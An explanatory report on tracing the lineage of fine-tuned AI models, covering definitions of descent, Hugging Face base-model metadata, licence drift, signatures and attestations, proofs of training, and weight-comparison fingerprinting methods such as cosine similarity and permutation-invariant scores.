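# Tracing the lineage of fine-tuned AI models with fingerprints and provenance records

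## What it means for one model to descend from another

Tracing the lineage of an AI model means working out which earlier model it came from and how people changed that model along the way. Few organisations train a large language model from scratch, because doing so takes a great deal of data and computing power. Most developers start from a model that somebody else has published and modify it, for example by teaching it tax law or Hindi, shrinking it to run on a laptop, or blending it with another model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of model repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, at 2.9 million in July 2026. Some publishers omit or misstate where their models came from. This matters to a company that wants people to respect its licence, and to anyone who hopes that safety tests on the original still hold for the modified copy.

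### How developers turn one model into another

A language model consists of an architecture (a fixed plan of calculations, arranged in layers) and weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers used in those calculations. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the probabilities fit the training text. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights. Developers save many during a training run, and two from different days of the same run are, strictly speaking, different models.

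A base model is a trained model that serves as the starting point for another. A derivative is a model made by changing the weights of a base model.

The most familiar change is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the notation θ′ = FT(θ, D, c), where θ stands for the existing weights, D for the new examples and c for settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The resulting model, θ′, is a descendant because its training starts from θ instead of random numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the direction of the weights, treated as a single long vector, which is why comparing weights can identify the parent.

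Some developers train an adapter instead of the whole model. The common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The modified matrix is W′ = W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter side of B and A is 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The developer can publish the adapter as a small file, which is useless without the base model, or add BA to W and publish the merged weights.

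Continued pretraining extends the base model's initial general training with a large body of new text, perhaps in another language or from one profession. It usually changes the weights more than fine-tuning does.

Other changes need no training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, so the model takes less memory and runs faster. Pruning deletes weights or whole layers. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, typically fine-tunes of a shared base model B, by a formula such as W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B). Each bracket is the change one fine-tune made to B, and each λ sets how much of that change to include. A merged model has several parents, so it doesn't fit in a tree where each model has only one. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* leaves merges out for that reason.

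Developers apply these steps one after another, often across companies. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B as a further-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had built that model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Distillation

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also has a second ancestor, of a sort, because DeepSeek trained it on answers written by its much larger R1 model. This is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". The student need not receive any of the teacher's weights. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats where a model's parameters came from and which teacher wrote the responses in its training data as separate questions. This model's parameters came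 from Alibaba's Qwen, and the responses came from DeepSeek's R1.

Weight comparison can establish only the first kind of descent. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared the distilled model with its Qwen parent and found a similarity of at least 0.999 on a coarse measure of shared ancestry. Comparing weights could not have identified R1, the model it was distilled from. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to weight forensics "by construction".

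People dispute whether a student model descends from its teacher, partly because money is at stake. Large providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Moon (2026) reports in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. If distillation counts as descent, a model's licence can extend to every model trained on its outputs. Otherwise, a developer can copy much of a teacher's ability and still truthfully name a different model as the parent.

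Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* define descent broadly. For the Gemma models they cover (Gemma 4 has its own licence), a "Model Derivative" includes any model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs so that the new model performs similarly to Gemma. This covers training on synthetic data that Gemma generated, but not the generated text itself.

### Cisco's definition, and a looser one

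The networking company Cisco published its Model Provenance Constitution in 2026 to set a single definition for all such cases. The document accompanies a software toolkit that compares models. Under its definition, two models are related if, and only if, a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. Meeting any one of five conditions is enough.

- Direct descent: training started from the other model's trained checkpoint.
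- Indirect descent: the developer distilled one model from the other.
- Mechanical transformation: somebody quantised, pruned, merged or converted the format of the weights.
- Identity: the files are the same, byte for byte.
- Transitivity: any sequence of the above leads from one model to the other.

Along with the conditions, Cisco lists eight patterns that look like descent but are not. Open LLaMA shares its architecture and its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) with Meta's Llama-2, but its makers trained it from scratch. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are two sizes in one family, and neither supplied weights to the other. T5 and mT5 share part of a name but were trained separately on different text. The other five patterns are a shared random seed, similar designs that separate teams arrived at, matching dimensions by coincidence, a shared vocabulary and a shared training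 objective. Cisco argues that if similar design counted as descent, a licence on one model would extend to every model in its architecture family, and audits would produce many false alarms.

The exclusion for size does not cover every small model. Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2 by pruning Llama-3.1 and then distilling, according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), so they are derivatives of larger models. Brand names are also an unreliable guide to descent. Of the 46 NVIDIA Nemotron models in one of the catalogues that Chang and colleagues studied, 27 start from Qwen weights, 10 from NVIDIA's own and 9 from Meta's Llama.

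Distillation is hard to fit into a definition based on weights, because a student model may receive none of its teacher's weights. Cisco still counts it as an indirect link, but Chang and colleagues, some of whom work at Cisco, add that only "formal" distillation qualifies and that training on synthetic data alone currently does not. Much of what people now call distillation is training on text generated by a teacher model, which is how Jang and colleagues define the term. So DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B clearly descends from Qwen, but it is unclear whether it also descends from R1 under the Constitution.

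*SoK*, a survey of fingerprinting methods by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), defines descent differently. It counts a model as derived if the model "inherits a substantial portion of its learned parameters" from the source, and consequently its behaviour. This makes descent a matter of degree, but the survey doesn't give a threshold for "substantial". A merge that takes 5% of its blend from some model is linked to that model under the Constitution, but arguably not derived from it under the survey's definition. A distilled student that starts from other weights doesn't meet the survey's definition, yet the survey's own benchmark includes distilled models among the derivatives. Those students probably started from the source's weights, since two weight-comparison methods separated them perfectly from unrelated models.

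A link between two models can meet a strict definition of descent and still be undetectable. Cisco's toolkit misjudged 4 of 111 test pairs, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). In one kind of failure, a developer had distilled a 12-layer model down to 4 layers of half the width, which left too little of the parent in the weights for the tool to detect the link.

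### Who wants the answer to be yes

In a licence dispute, the person who modified the model wants to hide its descent. Shao and colleagues assume an adversary who has the source model's weights, can change them at will and then claims to have built the result independently. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a real case from June 2024, when outsiders showed that the Llama3-V project was substantially a copy of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

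In a safety argument, the incentive is instead to claim descent. A company that deploys a derivative of a well-tested model would like to say that the tests cover its product too, so it may overstate the connection. It can name a parent that the model does not have, or name the right parent but leave out later changes, such as a last round of fine-tuning or a merge with an untested model. The EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI creates one such incentive. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that developers do not have to publish summaries of safety documents for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

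Most fingerprinting research studies whether a thief can remove evidence that one model descends from another. Someone who wants to benefit from another model's good reputation would instead forge that evidence, and a test that is very hard to evade might still be easy to fool with a forgery.

### What the tester can get at

How much a tester can learn depends mainly on access to the suspect model. If the model is openly published, the tester can download its weights and compare them directly with those of the candidate parent.

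With query access, the tester can only send prompts to the suspect model and read the answers, which is all that most commercial services allow. The tester may still have full access to the candidate parent. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), for example, uses the parent's internal next-token scores to choose revealing questions, and then needs only text from the suspect. With query access, the tester also can't be sure that the service is running the model it names. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) relays a report that China's internet regulator was investigating accusations that two developers pass user prompts on to Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic.

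Developers are best placed to trace lineage if they plan for it before releasing the base model. They can train in an embedded key, which is a secret prompt that makes the model give a secret response, and later try the prompt on suspected descendants. Shao and colleagues call this a watermark and use "fingerprint" only for features that nobody planted. Nobody can add a key to copies already in circulation, so this option is no longer available for most existing models.

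### Measuring how often a test is wrong

A test for descent usually gives a score, and the tester calls the suspect model a derivative if its score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose three true derivatives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four unrelated models score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the test catches two of the three derivatives, a true-positive rate of 67%. It also flags one of the four unrelated models, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false positive and still catches the same two derivatives. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three derivatives but still flags the one unrelated model.

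AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. In the example, the derivative scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

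A method with a higher AUC can still detect fewer derivatives when false positives must be rare. Shao and colleagues ran two query-based methods, TRAP and MET, on the same benchmark. TRAP had the higher AUC, 0.712 against 0.654. But when they set the threshold so that only 1% of unrelated models would trigger it, TRAP detected 23% of the derivatives and MET detected 36%. The second comparison matters more for accusations of theft and for safety arguments. In a safety argument, a false positive means that an unrelated model is credited with tests that nobody ran on it or any of its ancestors.

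Even a tiny false-positive rate adds up. *Witness Overlap* (2026) contains real counts for one query-based test: it found 146 of 160 true parent-and-child pairs and wrongly flagged 1 of 2,400 unrelated ones. That is a true-positive rate of 91% and a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. Run at the same rate against 2.9 million unrelated models, the test would flag some 1,200 of them. (One error in 2,400 is thin evidence for the rate, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.)

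The unrelated models in these calculations are control models, and a similarity score means very little without them. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied any derivation. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued over the score for days, until somebody compared it with scores for unrelated pairs, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

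### Why a safety claim belongs to one checkpoint

A safety claim is a stated finding about a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Evaluators reach it by sending prompts to one checkpoint and recording its responses. If somebody then changes the weights, those responses may change, and the only sure way to find out is to run the prompts again.

A derivative can behave differently from its base model even when their weights are nearly identical. Developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, and a small shift in the weights is enough to do that. It can also unintentionally weaken safeguards. Near-identical weights are therefore excellent evidence of descent but much weaker evidence that the base model's test results still hold for the derivative. Chang and colleagues likewise argue that lineage can identify a route by which a flaw or trait might have passed down, but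 that showing it did requires a separate evaluation of the derivative.

An exact copy of a model can behave differently from the original in use. Zhang and colleagues treat a deployed model as its weights plus its configuration, which includes the operator's standing instructions and the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. A test under one configuration may not predict behaviour under another.

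An inherited claim is a safety claim about a derivative that rests on tests of its base model. It needs support for two separate statements, that the derivative descends from the checkpoint the testers examined and that no modification in between changed the property they tested for.

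## Reading the declared record: model hub pages, bills of materials and signatures

The easiest evidence to get about a model's lineage is what its publisher has declared on a web page, in a technical report or in a signed file. Testers need this record even when they don't trust it, because a test for descent compares the suspect model with particular candidate parents, and the declared parent is the obvious one to try first.

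### The base-model field on Hugging Face

A model's page on Hugging Face displays a text file called a model card, which begins with a block of labelled fields that software can read. The publisher enters the parent's name on the site in the `base_model` field, or several names if the model is a merge. Another field, `base_model_relation`, gives the type of change. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists the types as finetune, adapter, quantized and merge. If the publisher leaves this field blank, the site infers the type.

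The site builds a "model tree" from these entries. Suppose model C names B as its base, and B names A. C's page then links to B, B's page links to A, and visitors to A's page can look up the models derived from it. The derived model's publisher can create a link alone, and nobody checks it. If B's publisher leaves the field empty, the trail from C stops at B, even though C's entry is correct.

Publishers can type the parent's name into a web form or edit the file directly, and many training libraries fill in the name automatically at upload. Automatic entries can have problems too. For example, an adapter's settings file records where the developer loaded the base model from, which may be a folder on their own computer.

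Hugging Face's *Building a model card* states that model cards are not required, so some entries exist only because someone other than the publisher asked for them. In *Add base_model metadata*, for example, Hugging Face staff member davanstrien proposed a model's missing entry, and the publisher accepted it. Hugging Face also ran a volunteer drive to collect more such corrections, according to Bin Adil and Aamir.

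### How many models name a parent

In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable information about the parent model for only 25.8%. Models trained from scratch have no parent to name, but this explains very little of the gap because, by their count, 99.6% of the models on the site in 2025 were fine-tuned.

Popular models have better records, but these are still often incomplete. Among the most-downloaded fifth of models, 54.3% lacked the information. Below the 40th percentile of downloads, the share without it was consistently above 88%.

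An accurate entry can also leave out most of the lineage. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models and found that at least 36% had no card. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3, to read the remaining cards and found that about 35% of those contained nothing useful about the model's origins. Together, these groups made up about 60% of all models. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the model's immediate parent. Many named only the root, the original model at the top of the tree. On that estimate, at most about a fifth of all models had a card that named the parent.

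Naming the root model may satisfy a licence, but it isn't enough for a safety argument. Suppose someone fine-tunes Llama-2 to remove its refusals, and someone else fine-tunes the result to write poetry. A card that lists Llama-2 as the poetry model's base is accurate but omits the removal of refusals, the step a safety evaluator most needs to know about.

### How entries go wrong

None of these counts gives the share of filled-in entries that are false. To measure that, researchers would have to establish each model's true parent in some other way. Bin Adil and Aamir did so for only 15 models, using documentation from the organisations that made them.

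Most known causes of error are mundane. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that break the record of the true lineage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* also lists simple mistakes and re-uploads, in which a third party posts a copy of somebody else's model. A publisher can also lie, for instance by describing a modified copy as a model trained from scratch.

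Confusion between versions is another cause. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 80 public adapters, 40 for each of two model families, and checked whether each would work with the auditors' version of the base model. Only six passed. The auditors used version 0.3 of Mistral 7B, but none of the 40 Mistral adapters declared that version as its base. Almost all declared version 0.1 or 0.2. The adapters' entries weren't false, and many of the adapters would work well on the right version, but a user who relied on the family name would have picked the wrong parent.

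### Licences along the chain

A licence is another clue to a model's descent, since a model under Meta's Llama licence probably contains Llama weights. But publishers often change the licence when they release a derivative. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared licences across 320,065 declared links between parent and child models. In 14.98% of them the child had a different licence, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, which obliges publishers to pass on its terms, was most often replaced by Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's use restrictions. Derivatives also had shorter model cards, on average about half the length of their parents', and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

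More licence terms are lost when developers build a model into an application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI-specific licences, which often forbid uses such as surveillance, survived the step from model to application in 4.2% of cases. Of 321 applications with a known licence that used the code-writing model StarCoder, 314 had dropped the model's terms. An earlier audit by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, covered far more models and projects and found that 35.5% of these steps removed restrictive clauses. The 2026 sample covers only popular models that declare their training data, so it may not be typical. On either figure, a permissive licence on an application is poor evidence that the underlying model had one.

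### Composer 2 and Tenet

Many commercial models never appear on a public hub, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish. Two recent products built on open models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had very different provenance records at launch.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning a base model. Within hours, VentureBeat reports, a developer known as Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays outgoing requests. One request contained a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor's Lee Robinson then confirmed that the company had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot also confirmed the use of Kimi K2.5 and described Cursor's access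 as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

So the base became public only after release. The identifier alone would have been weak evidence, because an operator can call a model anything, but both companies' statements agree with it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 and describes the training Cursor added: continued pretraining on mostly code, a short round of fine-tuning, and then large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Robinson estimated that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing power. By that estimate, Cursor's training used about three times as much as Moonshot's, so someone who knew only the parent's name would know little about why the product behaves as it does.

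The launch announcement from Harvey, which sells software to law firms, names the base of its model Tenet. *Tenet Research Preview* describes Tenet as a Kimi K3 base that Harvey trained further with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Fireworks AI's own account also describes it this way. Harvey reports that the developers trained a LoRA adapter across the whole network, using reinforcement learning on about 1,750 legal tasks and roughly 150 GPUs over two months. Another Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, graded the attempts, so it influenced Tenet without contributing any weights.

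This is a good declaration, but it relies on statements from two business partners, and Tenet's lineage may not cover everything a client uses. Harvey also describes separate models, which start from GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, that Tenet can call on to review documents and search a firm's files. A law firm that wanted to rely on safety tests of Kimi K3 would have to ask which models handle its work.

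Declaring a base model can have legal consequences. Kimi K3's licence requires some large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, with a threshold of $20 million in revenue over twelve months. The clause, quoted by Willison (2026), also covers derivative works. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* puts Harvey's annualised revenue above $350 million, but whether Harvey counts as a company that sells access to models depends on the licence's definition.

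Under European law, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the legal role of its provider only if the change is significant, according to The Next Web. The European Commission's rough threshold is a modification that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original. Tenet almost certainly falls well below that, which leaves most of the documentation duties with Moonshot. By Robinson's estimate, Composer 2 would be far above it.

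### File hashes and signatures

A publisher can replace the files behind a hub page without changing the page's address or a product name such as "Kimi K3". To tie a declaration to particular weights, the publisher can include a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from every byte of a file. The usual algorithm, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

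If the hashes of the deployed files match those in an evaluator's report, the evaluator tested exactly those weights. A mismatch is much less informative, because quantising a model or converting its files to another format changes every hash. One model can therefore be derived from another even if none of their hashes match.

Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't identify the publisher. A digital signature does. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for signing models, which works as follows:

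1. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the settings and the tokenizer as well as the weights, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key, a secret that only the publisher should hold, and distributes the signature alongside the model.
3. The downloader computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.
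4. The downloader checks the signature against the publisher's public key or certificate, and confirms that the key or certificate belongs to the publisher they expected.

Publishers who don't want to manage a long-lived key can use Sigstore, a public service that lets them sign by logging in to an existing account. It issues a certificate that expires within minutes and records the signing in a public log. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue under the OpenSSF specification. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with a personal key but doesn't require it.

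A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key or account signed these files, and that the files have not changed since. Anyone else who gains control of the key or account can sign files as the publisher. The signature also does not show how the weights were made. A company could download Alibaba's Qwen, rename it and sign it as its own work, and the signature would still be valid.

### Bills of materials

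A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. Software companies use these lists to find, for example, which of their products contain a faulty library. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are expanding to cover AI. CycloneDX treats a model as a component with its own provenance and licence, while SPDX is adding ways to record models, datasets and the relationships between them. A complete bill for a fine-tuned model would identify the base model by hash and list the training data, licences and any adapters.

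The formats define what to record, but someone still has to supply the facts. If software generates the bill of materials from a model card, the bill has the same gaps as the card, and only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets in metadata. Signing the bill proves who made the statement and that nobody has edited it, but not that it is true. The signature does give a customer someone to hold responsible if the statement turns out to be false.

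### Attestations of how a file was made

A build attestation is a signed statement about the process that produced a file. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a widely used framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a format for it. The statement describes the process, identifies the service that ran it, and gives the hashes of the inputs and the output.

A cloud platform could sign a statement that a fine-tuning run started from a checkpoint with hash A, ran a given training script on a dataset with hash D, and produced a checkpoint with hash B. If another company quantised B into a file with hash C, its platform would sign a statement linking B to C. A customer who has C can compute its hash and follow the statements back to A. If any step lacks a signed statement, the customer can follow the signed record back only as far as that step.

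What an attestation proves depends on who signs it. If the developer who fine-tuned the model signs, it is a self-report with a verified author. If the platform generates and signs it automatically, a dishonest developer would need the platform's help, or a flaw in its security, to fake one. SLSA's lowest level requires only that a record exists. The next requires a hosted platform to generate and sign the record, and the one above that requires the platform to keep its signing key out of reach of the user's code. Some processors use a built-in key to sign a measurement of the software they are running, so the customer trusts the chip's manufacturer instead of the platform's operator.

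Attestations of fine-tuning runs are still rare. They would suit a company that pays an outside firm to fine-tune a model and receives only API access to the result. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* gives this as a case where the customer can't observe the training. The customer could require a platform-signed attestation in the contract.

### Proving the training run itself

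Researchers have also tried to replace trust in the signer with evidence about the computation. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the developer save checkpoints at regular intervals during training, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

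The verifier needs the training data, a large archive of checkpoints and enough computing power to repeat part of the run. Even honest reruns on different hardware give slightly different numbers, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) showed that a forger can exploit weaknesses in the verification and pass it with much less computation than real training requires.

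A zero-knowledge proof of training offers a stronger guarantee. The developer publishes commitments, which fix the data and the weights without revealing them, and then a short proof that running a stated training algorithm on that data produces those weights. The verifier can check the proof without rerunning the training or seeing the data. If the starting weights are also fixed as those of a known base model, the proof would show that a stated fine-tuning run produced a given checkpoint.

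The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) demonstrated a system called Kaizen on an image model with 10 million parameters. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step on 16 images. The finished proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check. If the proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, one step for a 7-billion-parameter language model would take about a week, and a run of 1,000 steps would take about 20 years. Proving would have to become hundreds or thousands of times faster before developers could routinely attach proofs to fine-tuned language models.

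### What to collect before running any test

- The hash of every deployed file, together with the repository name and the exact revision. For a model available only through an API, collect the provider's written statement of the model and version, with its date.
- The declared parent and type of modification, with a note of who declared them and where. Save a dated copy of the page, because publishers can edit it.
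- The same information for each earlier model, back to one that somebody trained from scratch. Record a blank entry as unknown. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool never treats a missing parent as a contradiction, which is a sensible rule.
- Every known modification along the way, including adapters, merges and quantisation, with the training data and the amount of computing power if the developer gives them.
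- The settings and tokenizer files, which sometimes name a base model that the page leaves out.
- The licence at each step, and any change that the parent's terms would not allow.
- All signatures, bills of materials and attestations, with the signer's identity and the result of checking each one.
- The safety reports on the base model, with the hash or revision of the checkpoint that the evaluators tested. If a report gives only a product name, ask the evaluators which files they used.
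- Copies of, or access to, the models needed for comparison: the declared parent, its neighbouring versions (Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.2 as well as v0.3, for instance) and several control models with the same architecture.

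## Comparing weights when both models can be downloaded

With weight access to both models, a tester can check for descent directly. The simplest measure is cosine similarity. Write the weights of each model as one long list of numbers, a and b, multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if their directions are unrelated. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with ten models that other developers had built from it, including two that had been further pretrained in Chinese. All ten scored at least 0.995. Four separately trained models of the same size, including Meta's own LLaMA-2, scored 0.015 or less.

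### Why separate training runs end far apart

Training starts from random numbers, and two random lists of n numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, or roughly 0.00001 for seven billion weights. Training then changes both lists, but nothing makes them converge, because a vast number of different weight arrangements can do the same job. Each layer of Llama-2-7B, for example, has 11,008 hidden units (intermediate numbers that the layer computes and then combines), and their order doesn't affect the output, so a feature in unit 12 after one training run may be in unit 9,000 after another.

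Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, give a reason why these accidents last. Training moves weights only in directions that reduce the model's error. Rotating the model's internal coordinates and adjusting every layer to match changes neither the output nor the error, so the gradient in that direction is zero. In the ideal case, training therefore never rotates the coordinates, and the model keeps the orientation from its random start. The argument is exact for plain gradient descent but only approximate for AdamW, the optimiser most developers use. Even so, Zhang and Goldstein still find the orientation after trillions of tokens of further training.

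Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work and changes them in small steps. If the total change is one tenth as long as the original weight vector and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned weights is 1/√(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995, which is also the lowest score among the ten LLaMA derivatives. Zeng and colleagues also tried to push the weights away from the parent's by penalizing cosine similarity during fine-tuning. As the similarity fell, the model's benchmark scores dropped to chance.

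Long additional training moves the weights further. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured a cosine similarity of only 0.51 between Llama-2-7B and its descendant Llemma, a mathematics model. That is still far higher than unrelated models reach by chance.

### Lining up the two models

Before computing anything, the tester has to decide which matrix in one model corresponds to which in the other.

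1. Read both configuration files and note the number of layers, the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and the size of the vocabulary.
2. Convert both models to the same number format, and add any separate adapter to its base model's weights.
3. Compare each matrix with its counterpart, and keep the scores for each layer instead of averaging at once. A model with half its layers copied would otherwise look like a distant relative.
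4. If the numbers of layers differ, compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and look for a path through the resulting grid.
5. If the scores are low, check for reordered or rescaled weights.
6. Repeat everything with control models, preferably of the same architecture.

Step 4 can recover much of a model's history. The Korean company Upstage built its 48-layer SOLAR-10.7B from the 32-layer Mistral-7B. Zhang and Goldstein's grid for the two models shows the first 24 layers of Mistral followed by its last 24, so the middle 16 appear twice. This agrees with Upstage's technical report.

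Cisco's toolkit automates much of the procedure. It compares configuration files first and, if these don't settle the matter, computes five scores from the weights. Two scores compare token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token), one compares the normalisation layers, and one compares how the size of the weights changes with depth. The fifth is the cosine similarity between the two models' weights in a sample of layers. The toolkit also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the verdict, because separately trained models often share one. The first stage can declare two models related solely because their architecture specifications are identical. This seems inconsistent with Cisco's own rule that a shared design isn't descent, so a tester worried about false positives should compare the weights too.

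### Reordered and rescaled weights

Suppose a layer has two hidden units, with incoming weights 3 and 1 and outgoing weights 2 and 5. Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to 1 and 3 and the outgoing weights to 5 and 2. The network still computes the same output, but the cosine between the old and new incoming weights is (3×1 + 1×3)/10 = 0.6. When thousands of units are put in random order, the cosine falls close to zero. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, shuffled the hidden units of fine-tuned models from four families, and the cosine with the base model dropped by 0.93 to 0.99.

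Comparing the products of incoming and outgoing weights avoids this problem. In the example, these products add up to 3×2 + 1×5 = 11 before the swap and 1×5 + 3×2 = 11 after it. Doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the total either.

Zeng and colleagues apply this idea to the whole model. Let X be the embedding table, with one row per token. Attention, the part of a layer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, uses four matrices: query, key, value and output (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O). The feed-forward part, which contains the hidden units, uses W₁ and W₂. HuRef compares three terms:

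X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ,  X W_V W_O Xᵀ,  X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ

Someone can try to disguise a model by replacing W_Q with W_Q C and W_K with W_K (C⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix C, but C cancels in the first term. A permutation of the hidden units likewise cancels between W₁ and W₂, and a permutation of the embedding coordinates cancels between X and the matrix beside it. The result is a table with one row and one column per token. Eight of the ten LLaMA derivatives still scored above 0.99 on these terms, and the other two, both Chinese-language models, scored 0.94 and 0.91. No unrelated model scored above 0.04. Shuffling doesn't affect the terms, but heavy retraining changes them somewhat more than it changes the raw weights.

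Wang and colleagues keep only the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions, and rotating a matrix doesn't change them. When they permuted Llama-2-7B, its raw cosine with the original fell to 0.39, while their score stayed at 0.98. The score was also 0.98 for Camelidae-8x7B, a much larger model that its developers had expanded from Llama-2, where the raw cosine was 0.02. But singular values discard the directions of the weights, which hold most of the evidence. One version of the score was 0.50 between Llama-2 and the unrelated OPT-6.7B, where the raw cosine was zero.

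### How a shared average makes unrelated models look alike

The cosine similarity between unrelated models is near zero only if their weights scatter around zero. The weights in normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model, are an exception. Each layer has one weight per coordinate, and these weights usually start at exactly 1 and stay positive.

Take two unrelated models with four such weights each:

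a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8)
b = (1.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1)

The products add up to 1.32 + 0.72 + 1.08 + 0.88 = 4.00. The squared length of each list is 4.10, so the cosine is 4.00/4.10 = 0.976, which looks like near-proof of copying. Both lists have an average of 1. Subtract it, and they become:

a − 1 = (0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2)
b − 1 = (0.2, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1)

The products are now 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, so the cosine is also 0. All the similarity came from the shared average. A lightly fine-tuned copy of a, such as (1.11, 0.89, 1.19, 0.81), has a raw cosine with a of 0.99995 and a centred cosine of 0.998. Centring therefore keeps the match with the derivative and removes the match with the unrelated model. In general, two unrelated lists, each with average μ and spread σ, have a raw cosine of about μ²/(μ² + σ²), which approaches 1 when μ is large compared with σ.

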